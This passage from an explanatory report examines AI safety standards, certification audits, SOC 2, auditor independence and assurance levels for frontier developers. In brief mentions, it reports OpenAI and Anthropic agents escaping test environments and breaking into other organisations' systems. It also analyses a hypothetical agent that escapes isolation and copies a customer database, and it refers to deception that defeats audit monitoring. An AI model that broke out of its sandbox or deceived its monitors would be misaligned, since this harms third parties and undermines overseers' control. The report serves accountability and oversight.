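Clause 6 is the most relevant to safety. As Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* explains, the organisation has to work out what could go wrong, how serious it would be and how likely it is. It then chooses controls (measures for reducing risk), compares them with the list in the standard's Annex A, and gets management to approve how it will handle significant risks. It must also assess how each AI system could affect people and society, including through misuse.

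Advisera's *What is ISO 42001?* counts 38 controls in nine sections of Annex A. They cover topics such as data quality, event logs and telling users about incidents. An organisation may leave out a control if it documents why the control doesn't apply, according to Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?*. Another annex gives guidance on how to implement the controls, and the organisation may adopt, modify or ignore this guidance.

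The organisation also decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that each answer a million medical questions a day. One company accepts up to 1,000 dangerous answers a day, and the other accepts up to ten. Both can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 if they set their limits properly, measure the results and act when a chatbot exceeds its limit. An auditor might object that the first company's limit contradicts its own policy or impact assessment, but the standard sets no maximum error rate that the auditor could cite.

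This flexibility is justified because the same text has to apply to a bank, a hospital and a company that trains frontier models, and no single error rate would make sense for all of them.

### NIST's voluntary framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after consulting widely on the text. NIST is a government agency, but the framework is voluntary guidance. It groups suggested outcomes under four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities. "Map" covers the setting in which people will use a system and the harm it could do. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to deal with first and how.

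NIST suggests that an organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate and record that decision. It also suggests that, before releasing a system, the organisation have evidence that the system is safe and that its remaining risk is within that tolerance. NIST therefore leaves the limit to the organisation, as ISO and IEC do.

A company cannot fail the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). One that describes itself as "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" may have worked through every outcome in the framework or only a few it chose, and the claim is equally hard to disprove either way. However, the framework is free, and a small firm can start using it to improve its AI work without hiring an auditor.

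### A system card as evidence for the standard

Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a "hazard-aware" system card in *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) and compare it with ISO/IEC 42001. They borrow from the way the software industry tracks security flaws. Their card gives each known hazard an identifier, lists the safeguard against it, and records whether the developer has fixed it, and in which version.

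Their example is an imaginary health chatbot that gives dangerous advice when users frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer labels the hazard ASH-2025-0142, tightens a filter, changes the chatbot's standing instructions and publishes version 1.3 of its system card. A hospital that uses the chatbot could then check whether its version includes the fix. With most of today's system cards, it would have to ask the developer.

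Sidhpurwala and colleagues match the contents of the card to parts of the standard:

| In the card | In ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Limitations and known biases | Impact assessment (clause 6.1.4, Annex A.5) |
| Origin of the data | Controls on data (A.7) |
| Test results | Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) |
| Version history | Documented information (clause 7.5) |
| Hazard identifiers and fixes | Risk treatment (clause 6.1.3), repairs and updates (A.6.2.6), communication of incidents (A.8.4) |

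They conclude that good cards would be useful evidence in an audit under ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor can learn from a card how a company documents hazards, but the company's conformity to the standard doesn't show customers which hazards a particular chatbot has.

Without a central body, developers would assign the hazard identifiers themselves, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit could lead to overlaps and confusion. The card also sets no limit on how many unfixed hazards a system can have. But the researchers want cards to be machine-readable, so a buyer could write its own rule for which systems are acceptable, such as refusing to install any system whose card lists a hazard without a safeguard.

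### Harmonised standards in the European Union

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, and for high-risk systems. The high-risk category covers AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring and law enforcement, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as lifts. The act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as an appropriate level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are meant to turn these requirements into technical specifications.

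When CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the European Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which would have to show that the provider does not comply. A provider may use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough.

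The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The rules will now apply to uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

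The first of the standards is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. It covers one of the ten requested areas, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in saying "This standard changes everything." In late October the standards for the other areas, including risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity, were still in development.

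#### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The Commission could have relied on ISO/IEC 42001, but decided that its goals and definitions did not match those of the act. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) set out the differences in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a presentation for BSI, which sells certification and so has an interest in companies wanting both standards. EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. By this definition, a hiring program that satisfies employers is still of poor quality if it unlawfully rejects older applicants.

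ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation, which can select its own controls. EN 18286 also requires evidence for each AI system, and covers duties such as monitoring a system after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. EN 18286 is still a management-system standard and doesn't set an accuracy score that a hiring program must reach.

A frontier developer might want to use EN 18286 for a general-purpose model. Naderi and colleagues estimate that, at a company without high-risk systems, an auditor could fully assess about 47% of the standard, and another 37% after reinterpreting it. The remaining 16% or so would lose its meaning. They warn that "quality" could then become an almost empty claim, because the standard defines it by legal requirements aimed at high-risk systems.

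### What a CE mark on an AI system will mean

Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider of a high-risk system must assess it, sign an EU declaration of conformity and add the CE mark. The act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them the provider does the assessment without an outside body. In the eighth, biometrics (such as face recognition), the provider can choose to do the same only if it has applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications approved by the Commission. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing procedure for the product, which often involves an outside body.

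If a recruitment firm built a program on Claude to rank job applications, the firm would sign the EU declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on its program. Claude itself would not carry the mark, because the EU AI Act provides for CE marking of high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. The firm could use Anthropic's system card as part of its evidence, but would still have to test how its own program ranks applicants.

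Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft, manufacturers can't take a product out of the high-risk category by following harmonised standards and doing their own checks, although some had hoped to. The draft also treats software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component, even if the maker describes it as an efficiency feature, because a failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or an explosion.

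### The Code of Practice and the Model Report

By October 2026 the European Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament. The Commission instead refers developers to the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with its support and completed in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, and Meta declined.

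Under the code's chapter on safety and security, developers of the most capable models agree to write a safety framework and to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on this chapter. This developer always assesses the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people. It sends its Model Report before release, and normally repeats the full assessment of its most capable model at least every six months. It gives outside evaluators access to versions with minimal safeguards, unless the model counts as no more dangerous than one it has already assessed.

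A Model Report and a system card can describe the same tests, but the Model Report is for a regulator, the AI Office. The public may see only a summary of the report, or nothing. The AI Office can ask the developer follow-up questions and compare its report with those of its competitors.

The code resembles a standard in that people outside the company wrote its requirements, some of which are easy to check. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment to assign four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An inspector can ask who holds each one. The commitment also requires the company to promote a "healthy risk culture", and inspectors might easily disagree about whether the company has one.

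The code lets developers set the most important limits themselves. METR notes that the code does not prescribe the risk tiers in METR's example, which define how dangerous a model has to be before it needs stronger safeguards. A developer that follows the code also gets no presumption of conformity, because only harmonised standards can provide one under the AI Act.

### Turning a system card into a declaration of conformity

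An EU declaration of conformity for a high-risk AI system is a short document that someone at the provider signs and dates. It identifies the system and the provider, refers to any standards the provider used, and states on the provider's sole responsibility that the system conforms. If Anthropic wanted to turn the system card for Haiku 5.5 into such a declaration, it could do most of the work in an afternoon and keep the test results in a technical file.

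Anthropic could not state in the model card for Haiku 5.5 that the model conforms to a safety standard, because no such standard exists for it. Anthropic could cite its own Responsible Scaling Policy, but readers would learn only that Anthropic judged the model to have met the company's own requirements. A statement of conformity would need a pass mark and requirements set by someone else.

Suppose a standards committee supplied both by requiring models to refuse at least 95% of requests for forbidden work. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% in Anthropic's test, so it would fail if the requirement applied to the model alone. That figure doesn't include the product's extra safeguards, so the committee would first have to decide whether the requirement applied to the model or the product.

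The committee would also have to decide how to count the test's 610 runs, which repeat 61 requests ten times each. If it looked only at the observed refusal rate, a model could pass with 30 failures to refuse. If it required 95% confidence that the true rate was high enough, and treated the runs as independent, it could allow only 21. If it kept that confidence requirement but counted each request as a single trial, the model would have to refuse all 61.

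Someone then has to write the requests. Developers could train their models on a published list, and a developer that wrote its own requests could choose easy ones. The committee might have an independent laboratory write the requests, keep them secret, and replace them regularly.

Even then, Anthropic's declaration would be a first-party statement and could be wrong. But "conforms" would mean the same for Anthropic as for its competitors, and an authority could test the claim. Customers would still need the system card, because two models that refuse 95.1% and 99.9% of forbidden requests could both conform, and only the published results would show the difference.

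### Whether frontier models can have a pass mark yet

Standards take a long time to write. Nearly three and a half years passed between the Commission's request and the day EN 18286 took legal effect, even though that standard doesn't depend on a test of a model's abilities. A frontier developer releases several generations of models in that time. If a committee had based a cybersecurity limit on ExploitBench, it would have had to start again once GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

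Bisconti and Galisai, who write about AI systems in general, describe further difficulties. A model can give different answers to the same question, and a small change in the data can greatly reduce its performance. Harmful behaviour may appear only with particular prompts and tools. They also argue that a general standard can't set meaningful limits for every use, because a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards for the methods and separate limits for each sector. This suits a hospital's diagnostic tool, but it is harder to apply to a frontier model, which may be used for both content moderation and medicine.

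A bad pass mark could also do harm. Developers would train their models to pass the test, and buyers might stop reading about the risks the test left out.

Bisconti and Galisai nevertheless consider standards necessary and suggest ways around some of these problems. Laboratories could check that a measured property stays within stated limits, without expecting identical answers each time. Developers could supply a test environment where outsiders can rerun the tests. Committees could require testers to regularly update their collections of attacks, so that the requirement stays the same while the tests change. Where nobody knows the right limit, a standard could require a gradual release with close monitoring.

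A pass mark can also be based on the effort an attack would take. Security laboratories already rate smart cards by the time, expertise and equipment an attacker would need. A similar AI standard might require that a skilled team given 500 hours not find a jailbreak that works on most dangerous requests. Such a test would not saturate as a fixed list of questions does, but the standards committee would have to agree on what counts as a skilled team.

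Developers already use limits to decide which safeguards a model needs, and anyone who thinks limits are premature has to account for that too. If tests are too immature for a committee to set a limit, they are also a weak basis for a limit set by one company. The company can correct its limit within weeks, which a committee can't do, but it can also move the limit to suit its release schedule.

Some requirements can be checked without testing a model's abilities. A committee could require that cybersecurity tests run without an internet connection, that agents can't alter the logs of their own actions, and that filters cover all the traffic they are supposed to cover. An inspector could check each of these today, and might have found the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters much sooner. A limit on how much a model may help with a biological weapon would be much harder to agree on, partly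 because few people are qualified to write the test and attackers could learn what to ask from a published version.

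## What a certificate attests

Auditors from certification bodies visit some AI developers to examine risk assessments, test records and access rights. They check the developer's management system against ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no limit on what a model may do. If the system passes, the certifier attests that it met the standard's requirements within a stated scope, as far as the auditors could tell from the evidence they sampled. *ISO/IEC 17021-1 Conformity Assessment*, a page from the American accreditation board ANAB, describes such certification as "one means of providing assurance" that an organisation has put a management system in place.

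### From application to renewal

Certifiers of management systems must themselves follow a standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Accreditors publish guides to it, including *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), slides from the International Accreditation Service (IAS), and *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), a questionnaire for certifiers from the Philippine accreditor PAB. Suppose Larkfield, an imaginary developer with a chatbot and a research laboratory, wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

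Larkfield first proposes a scope for the certificate, which could cover everything the company does or only the sale of access to its chatbot, leaving out the laboratory where it trains and tests new models. The scope may be narrow, but the certifier must not describe it misleadingly. Larkfield must also name any consultant who helped it build the management system. Certifiers may not sell such advice, and if a firm related to the certifier has advised Larkfield, the certifier must wait at least two years before certifying it.

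The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read Larkfield's policies and procedures, check that it has planned internal audits and management reviews, and decide whether it is ready for stage 2. They tell Larkfield about any weaknesses that could count against it later.

In Stage 2, auditors visit Larkfield to check whether it does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and read records. They can't read everything, so they take samples, and IAS notes that the audit report must include a disclaimer about the sampling. By the rule of three, if an auditor picks 30 test records at random and finds nothing wrong, up to about 10% of all the records could still be faulty. Auditors often choose records by judgement instead, which may find more problems but makes that calculation unreliable.

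A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. The auditor must name the requirement and give the evidence, for example that Larkfield's rules call for a manager's approval before each release and that two of twelve releases had none. The auditor must not suggest a cause or a solution, because that would be consultancy. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, and minor otherwise.

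People who did not take part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. Larkfield must first correct any major nonconformity, and if the certifier can't verify the correction within six months of the audit, it has to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, a plan to correct it is enough, so a newly certified company may still have known faults.

The certificate gives Larkfield's name and sites, the standard, the scope, the dates and an identification number. A real certificate, issued by A-LIGN (2025) to the software company Automation Anywhere, lists features built on models from Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex and AWS Bedrock. It covers how Automation Anywhere manages its use of these models, but not the work of the companies that trained them.

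Auditors return for a surveillance visit at least once a calendar year, and the first visit must come within 12 months of the certification decision. These visits are shorter than a full audit, but they always cover earlier nonconformities, complaints, changes at the company and the way it advertises its certificate. In the third year, the certifier does a fuller audit for renewal. IBM's cloud business, for example, has held a security certificate since October 2014. Bureau Veritas (2026) audited it for renewal on 9 August 2026 and extended the certificate to 1 October 2029, provided the management system continues to operate satisfactorily.

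#### Who checks the certifier

An accreditation body assesses a certifier's staff and procedures and may observe the certifier's audits. Accreditation covers only specific standards. The *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) that the British accreditor UKAS issued to Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic, lists the standards for which Schellman may issue certificates under UKAS accreditation. A certifier might be accredited for information security but not for AI, so a buyer should check that the accreditation covers the standard on the certificate.

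ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, setting additional rules to ensure that certifiers of AI management systems have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that develop or use AI. Anthropic had announced its certificate six months earlier, so the first audit of a frontier developer came before these rules.

### Anthropic's certificate and IBM's

Schellman issued both certificates under accreditation from ANAB. Anthropic's announcement describes what was certified only as "our AI management system". It doesn't give the sites, products or activities in scope, and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate itself. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) doesn't give the scope either. Anthropic's help page on its credentials says that its list is for commercial products, such as its API (the service through which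 other companies' software uses Claude), and there is a separate page for consumer products. A buyer who wants to know whether the certificate covers training new models or testing unreleased ones has to read the scope on the certificate.

In the announcement, Anthropic describes the certificate as independent validation that it has a "comprehensive framework" for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. An audit under ISO/IEC 42001 examines such a framework, although "comprehensive" is Anthropic's word. Anthropic also hopes the certificate will assure the public of its "strong commitment to AI safety". The auditors can check whether managers adopted a policy and funded and staffed it, which is some evidence of commitment. They did not compare that commitment with the size of the risks from Anthropic's models.

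The scope of IBM's certificate is clearer. It covers the AI management system for IBM's Granite language models, according to Gauthier and Leist in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. IBM completed the process in under three months, and the auditors found no nonconformities. IBM also holds a much broader certificate for the information security system that supports its software worldwide, so a reader could easily assume the AI certificate is equally broad.

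The announcement goes well beyond that scope. Gauthier and Leist, both of IBM, write that the certificate gives organisations a "trusted foundation" for using Granite in high-stakes settings, including healthcare. An IBM vice-president calls Granite the first open model family "to meet that bar", though the auditors didn't measure the models. In the trade press, TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* also describes the models themselves as "ISO 42001 certified". Anyone can download Granite and connect it to a hospital's records, and IBM's management system doesn't govern how that person uses it.

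ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to forbid clients from implying that a management-system certificate covers a product. Certifiers can demand a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the certificate. Schellman would have to decide whether IBM's wording breaks that rule. But in the announcement, Schellman's own chief executive says her team is proud to be IBM's "partner on this journey".

Other companies describe their scope more carefully. ServiceNow states in a footnote to its announcement that the certificate covers only the management system supporting its AI products. Oracle lists several management systems with separate scopes, including one for its cloud AI services and another for health services.

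#### Other developers

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate for four services in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. One of the services is Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. AWS's certificate covers how AWS runs Bedrock, so a customer using Claude there would need Anthropic's certificate to learn about how Anthropic manages its own work. The software company Anaplan also names Microsoft as a certificate holder but doesn't say what Microsoft's certificate covers.

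It is unclear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table updated on 28 July, doesn't list the standard. But the table also omits two security standards that appear on OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, so the omission doesn't prove that OpenAI has no certificate. Of two websites that track suppliers' credentials, EFROS found no certificate as of May 2026, while StackPosture marked one as verified on 10 June. Neither is strong evidence, and a customer could settle the question by asking OpenAI for the certificate number and the certifier's name.

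### Security credentials

Anthropic's help page lists four items under the question "What Certifications has Anthropic obtained?", but only two are certificates, one for ISO/IEC 42001 and one for ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. A third item is a product configuration suitable for American health data, for which Anthropic will sign the legally required contract. The fourth, SOC 2, is a report by accountants.

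ISO/IEC 27001 certification uses the same kind of audit and three-year cycle as ISO/IEC 42001. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, ISO/IEC 27001 concentrates on protecting information through measures such as access control, encryption and network security, while ISO/IEC 42001 adds controls for issues such as bias and human oversight.

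For a SOC 2 report, a company's managers describe their system and state that its controls are suitable. An independent accounting firm then examines the controls and gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year. Accountants call a SOC 2 report an attestation report, which is confusing because a certification is also an attestation under ISO/IEC 17000.

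| | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 Type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines | How an organisation manages its AI work | How it manages information security | Whether particular controls worked over a past period |
| Assessor | Certification body | Certification body | Accounting firm |
| Result | Certificate, usually for three years | Certificate, usually for three years | Report with an opinion and test results |
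| What outsiders usually see | Certificate and scope | Certificate and scope | A badge; customers can request the report |
| Rating of a model's behaviour | None | None | None |

A customer can learn more from a SOC 2 report than from a certificate, because the report describes the auditor's tests and lists the controls that failed. A company can receive a favourable opinion even if some controls failed, so customers need to read the whole report.

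SOC 2 has five categories of criteria: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). OpenAI's latest report covers the first four. ChatGPT could recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, in an encrypted conversation that only the customer can read, while satisfying every control in the report.

The SOC 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, a period that ended eleven days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents first reached the internet in May, within that period, but a SOC 2 report covers only a defined system. OpenAI's table of what is in scope lists commercial products, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, but not its internal research tests. Some of the listed products have only two of the three credentials the table covers.

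### If a certified developer's agent breaks into another company

Suppose Larkfield has held its certificate for a year when an agent in a cybersecurity test gets onto the internet and copies another company's customer database.

The first thing to check is the certificate's scope. If it covers only the sale of the chatbot, the test was outside it, though the certifier might still ask whether the chatbot relies on the same monitoring that missed the break-in. If the scope includes "development and testing of AI models", the certifier has to consider whether Larkfield broke a requirement.

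ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how Larkfield manages its work. It has no requirement that agents never break into other companies, so the finding depends on what happened before and after the break-in.

| What the auditors find | Relevant part of the standard | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had isolated the test, but one setting was wrong. Monitoring caught the agent within an hour | Clause 8, carrying out plans | Minor nonconformity, or none |
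| Staff were supposed to check the isolation before each test, and nobody had done so for six months | Clause 8 | Major nonconformity |
| Larkfield had never considered that an agent might escape, although competitors had reported escapes | Clause 6, assessing risks | Probably major |
| The same fault had caused an earlier escape, and Larkfield had not corrected it | Clause 10, correcting failures | Major, with a risk of suspension |

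Larkfield may not have to tell its certifier about an accident straight away. PAB asks whether certifiers require clients to report, without delay, anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. Its examples are changes such as a new owner or site, not accidents. Larkfield's managers could argue that their system still works. Certifiers of workplace safety systems have a clearer rule that clients must report serious accidents.

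The certifier may hear about the break-in from the news or from the victim, who can file a complaint. It would then have to consider whether Larkfield's management system is effective, and could send auditors at short notice. If they found a major nonconformity, Larkfield would have to explain its cause and correct it, and the certifier would check that the correction worked. The certifier could also remove testing from the scope, or suspend the certificate if Larkfield had "persistently or seriously failed" to meet the requirements. Most suspensions last no more than six months, after which the certifier either restores the certificate, reduces its scope or withdraws it.

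In the first row of the table, the certificate could properly remain in force. Larkfield had a plan, noticed the failure quickly and can show that it fixed the cause, which is how the standard expects a management system to deal with mistakes. A kettle factory can likewise keep its ISO 9001 certificate after selling a faulty kettle if it finds the cause and recalls the rest of the batch. Even a court ruling that the break-in was illegal wouldn't automatically end the certificate, because a certification audit, as IAS notes, "is not a legal compliance audit".

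This is reasonable, but it makes the certificate hard for outsiders to interpret. If Larkfield's certificate is still valid a month after the break-in, the certifier may have investigated thoroughly and been satisfied, or it may have done nothing. Certifiers keep most of what they learn confidential. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* promises to look into complaints and list suspensions in a public directory, but the firm doesn't publish complaints about its clients unless a court requires it.

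Anthropic announced its certificate more than a year before its models broke into three organisations' systems during tests in 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance register still listed the certificate after Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, but the listing doesn't show whether those tests were within the certificate's scope or whether Schellman looked into them.

### Whether auditors are strict with clients who pay them

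Larkfield chooses its certifier, pays the fee and can go elsewhere next time, which could tempt the certifier to be lenient. The rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 are meant to limit that temptation, although the client still pays. Certifiers must assess threats to their impartiality, including financial ones, and may not suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant. Schellman also has an independent committee to safeguard its impartiality.

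The best evidence on the effect of payment comes from factories in India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the state of Gujarat. The plants had to have their pollution audited every year, and normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a different system, with four changes:

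- The researchers chose the auditor at random.
- The auditor's fee was fixed and came from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, probably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

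Because the plants were assigned at random, the difference between the two groups is strong evidence that the new system made auditors more honest. But the researchers made all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It also can't give an error rate for AI certifiers. A pollution auditor records a number that somebody else can measure again the next week, while a certifier judges things like whether a risk assessment is adequate, so a lenient certifier can more easily avoid being caught. But large certifiers have accreditation and a reputation to lose, which may make them more careful than a small local firm.

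Another problem is that the companies most eager for a certificate may be those that most need to look trustworthy. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) compared websites that carried a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with other popular websites, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

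Edelman argues that TRUSTe checked applicants too lightly to keep dishonest sites out, which gave those sites a good reason to apply. The seal itself probably didn't make sites worse. Sites with a competing seal, which had stricter entry requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. There are too few frontier developers to repeat Edelman's comparison for ISO/IEC 42001, but his results suggest looking at how often a certifier refuses or withdraws certificates, a figure few certifiers advertise.

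#### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026 the American start-up Delve faced much more serious accusations. Delve sells software that collects the evidence a company needs for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, and puts the company in touch with an auditor. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports the claim that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing.

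The accusers are anonymous former customers who call themselves DeepDelver. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, they worked from a leaked internal spreadsheet and found that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. They also claim that drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions. The American Bazaar quotes their allegation that Delve gave customers false evidence of board meetings and tests "that never happened". In *Delve*, DeepDelver also says that the company hosts web pages for its customers listing security measures those customers never put in place.

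Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could plausibly explain much of the repeated text, since auditors reuse wording and a mistake in a template would appear in every report. But if DeepDelver is right about the drafts, templates don't explain how an auditor could reach a conclusion before doing any tests. The accusations remain unproven, and the accusers are hard to question because they are anonymous.

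Several customers, including the AI coding company Lovable, have announced they are moving to Delve's competitors. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves be liable. They may also have unknowingly passed false assurances on to their own customers.

The case shows why the separation between adviser and auditor matters. If one company could collect the evidence, write the conclusions and choose who signs them, the auditor's signature would add almost nothing. None of the departing customers that Inc. names is a frontier developer, and the case is not evidence against Schellman. Buyers can partly protect themselves by looking up the auditor independently. Anyone can look up a Schellman certificate in the company's *ISO Certificate Directory* by company name or certificate number.

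### What certification offers that a system card does not

Anthropic's system cards include work by outside testers, but Anthropic decides whom to invite and what to publish. A certifier also works by agreement with its client, and its full report normally stays private. However, once the two have agreed on the scope, the certifier's auditors can ask for records the developer would rather not show. A developer that refuses follow-up surveillance visits can lose its certificate.

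The requirements also come from outside the company, so Anthropic can't change them before the next audit, as it can with its Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer still sets many of its own targets under ISO/IEC 42001, but the auditors can hold it to them.

Repeat visits may be the most useful difference. A system card describes a model at release, whereas auditors return each year to check whether the company corrected last year's faults. For example, Anthropic's first surveillance visit was due by January 2026, when its bioweapon filters were still missing from contractors' conversations. If those conversations were in scope, an auditor might have noticed the gap by asking for proof that the filters were running.

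The auditor would also have had to pick the right conversations to check. Suppose people use a developer's models through 40 separate channels, one of which lacks filters. An auditor who checks eight channels at random has a 20% chance of finding the fault. If the fault lasts for three annual visits and the auditor draws a new sample each time, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An internal team that monitors every channel would be much more likely to find the fault, and the auditor could help most by checking that such a team exists and does its job.

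Finally, a certifier can withdraw a certificate. A developer may correct a system card or stop referring to it, but no outside body can declare the card invalid. A hospital that buys an AI service can require the supplier to keep its certificate, and reserve the right to end the contract if the certifier suspends it.

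## Independent audits and evaluations of developers

Certifiers check how a developer manages its work. Other outsiders test its models, criticise its risk reports or investigate how it runs its research, usually without issuing a certificate. Developers and journalists call almost all of this work "independent", but the people who do it differ widely in what they can see and publish.

### Tests, reviews and audits

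An outside test measures what a model can do or tends to do, as when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs simulated attacks. An outside review checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions of a document the developer wrote, such as a risk report. An audit compares a company's systems and practices with criteria set in advance, using records the company doesn't publish.

| | Outside test | Outside review | Audit |
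|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider sees | The model, sometimes with safeguards off | The developer's report, sometimes including passages the public can't read | Models, internal records and staff |
| Who usually pays | The tester, a government or the developer | The reviewer's funders or the developer | The developer |
| Who sets the question | The tester, often after negotiation | Largely the developer, which chose the claims | A law, a standard or a contract |
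| Who may publish | The tester, if it used public access; otherwise the contract decides | The contract decides | The company gets the full report; the public may get a summary |

The details vary by contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers generally negotiate separate, confidential agreements with evaluators, and that some system cards don't name the evaluators.

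Outsiders who evaluate developers without needing their permission can publish freely, but they have little access to internal information. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, published grades for eight developers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025), eight experts scored the companies on 35 indicators. OpenAI and Anthropic received the highest grade, C+, and Alibaba Cloud the lowest, D−. The experts relied on public material and the companies' answers to a survey, so they couldn't check internal records. METR had much better access when it investigated the pace of research at Anthropic, but the company redacted much of the evidence from the public version.

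### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence people can place in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is. A high-level audit could still conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

What auditors can learn depends largely on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can inspect everything inside the model, including its weights. Grey-box access is in between.

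| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Anything the company conceals; differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed models; problems outside the sample |
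| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major hidden training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they can't test. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It rated AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible as of January 2026. It estimates, with a great deal of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million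 or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

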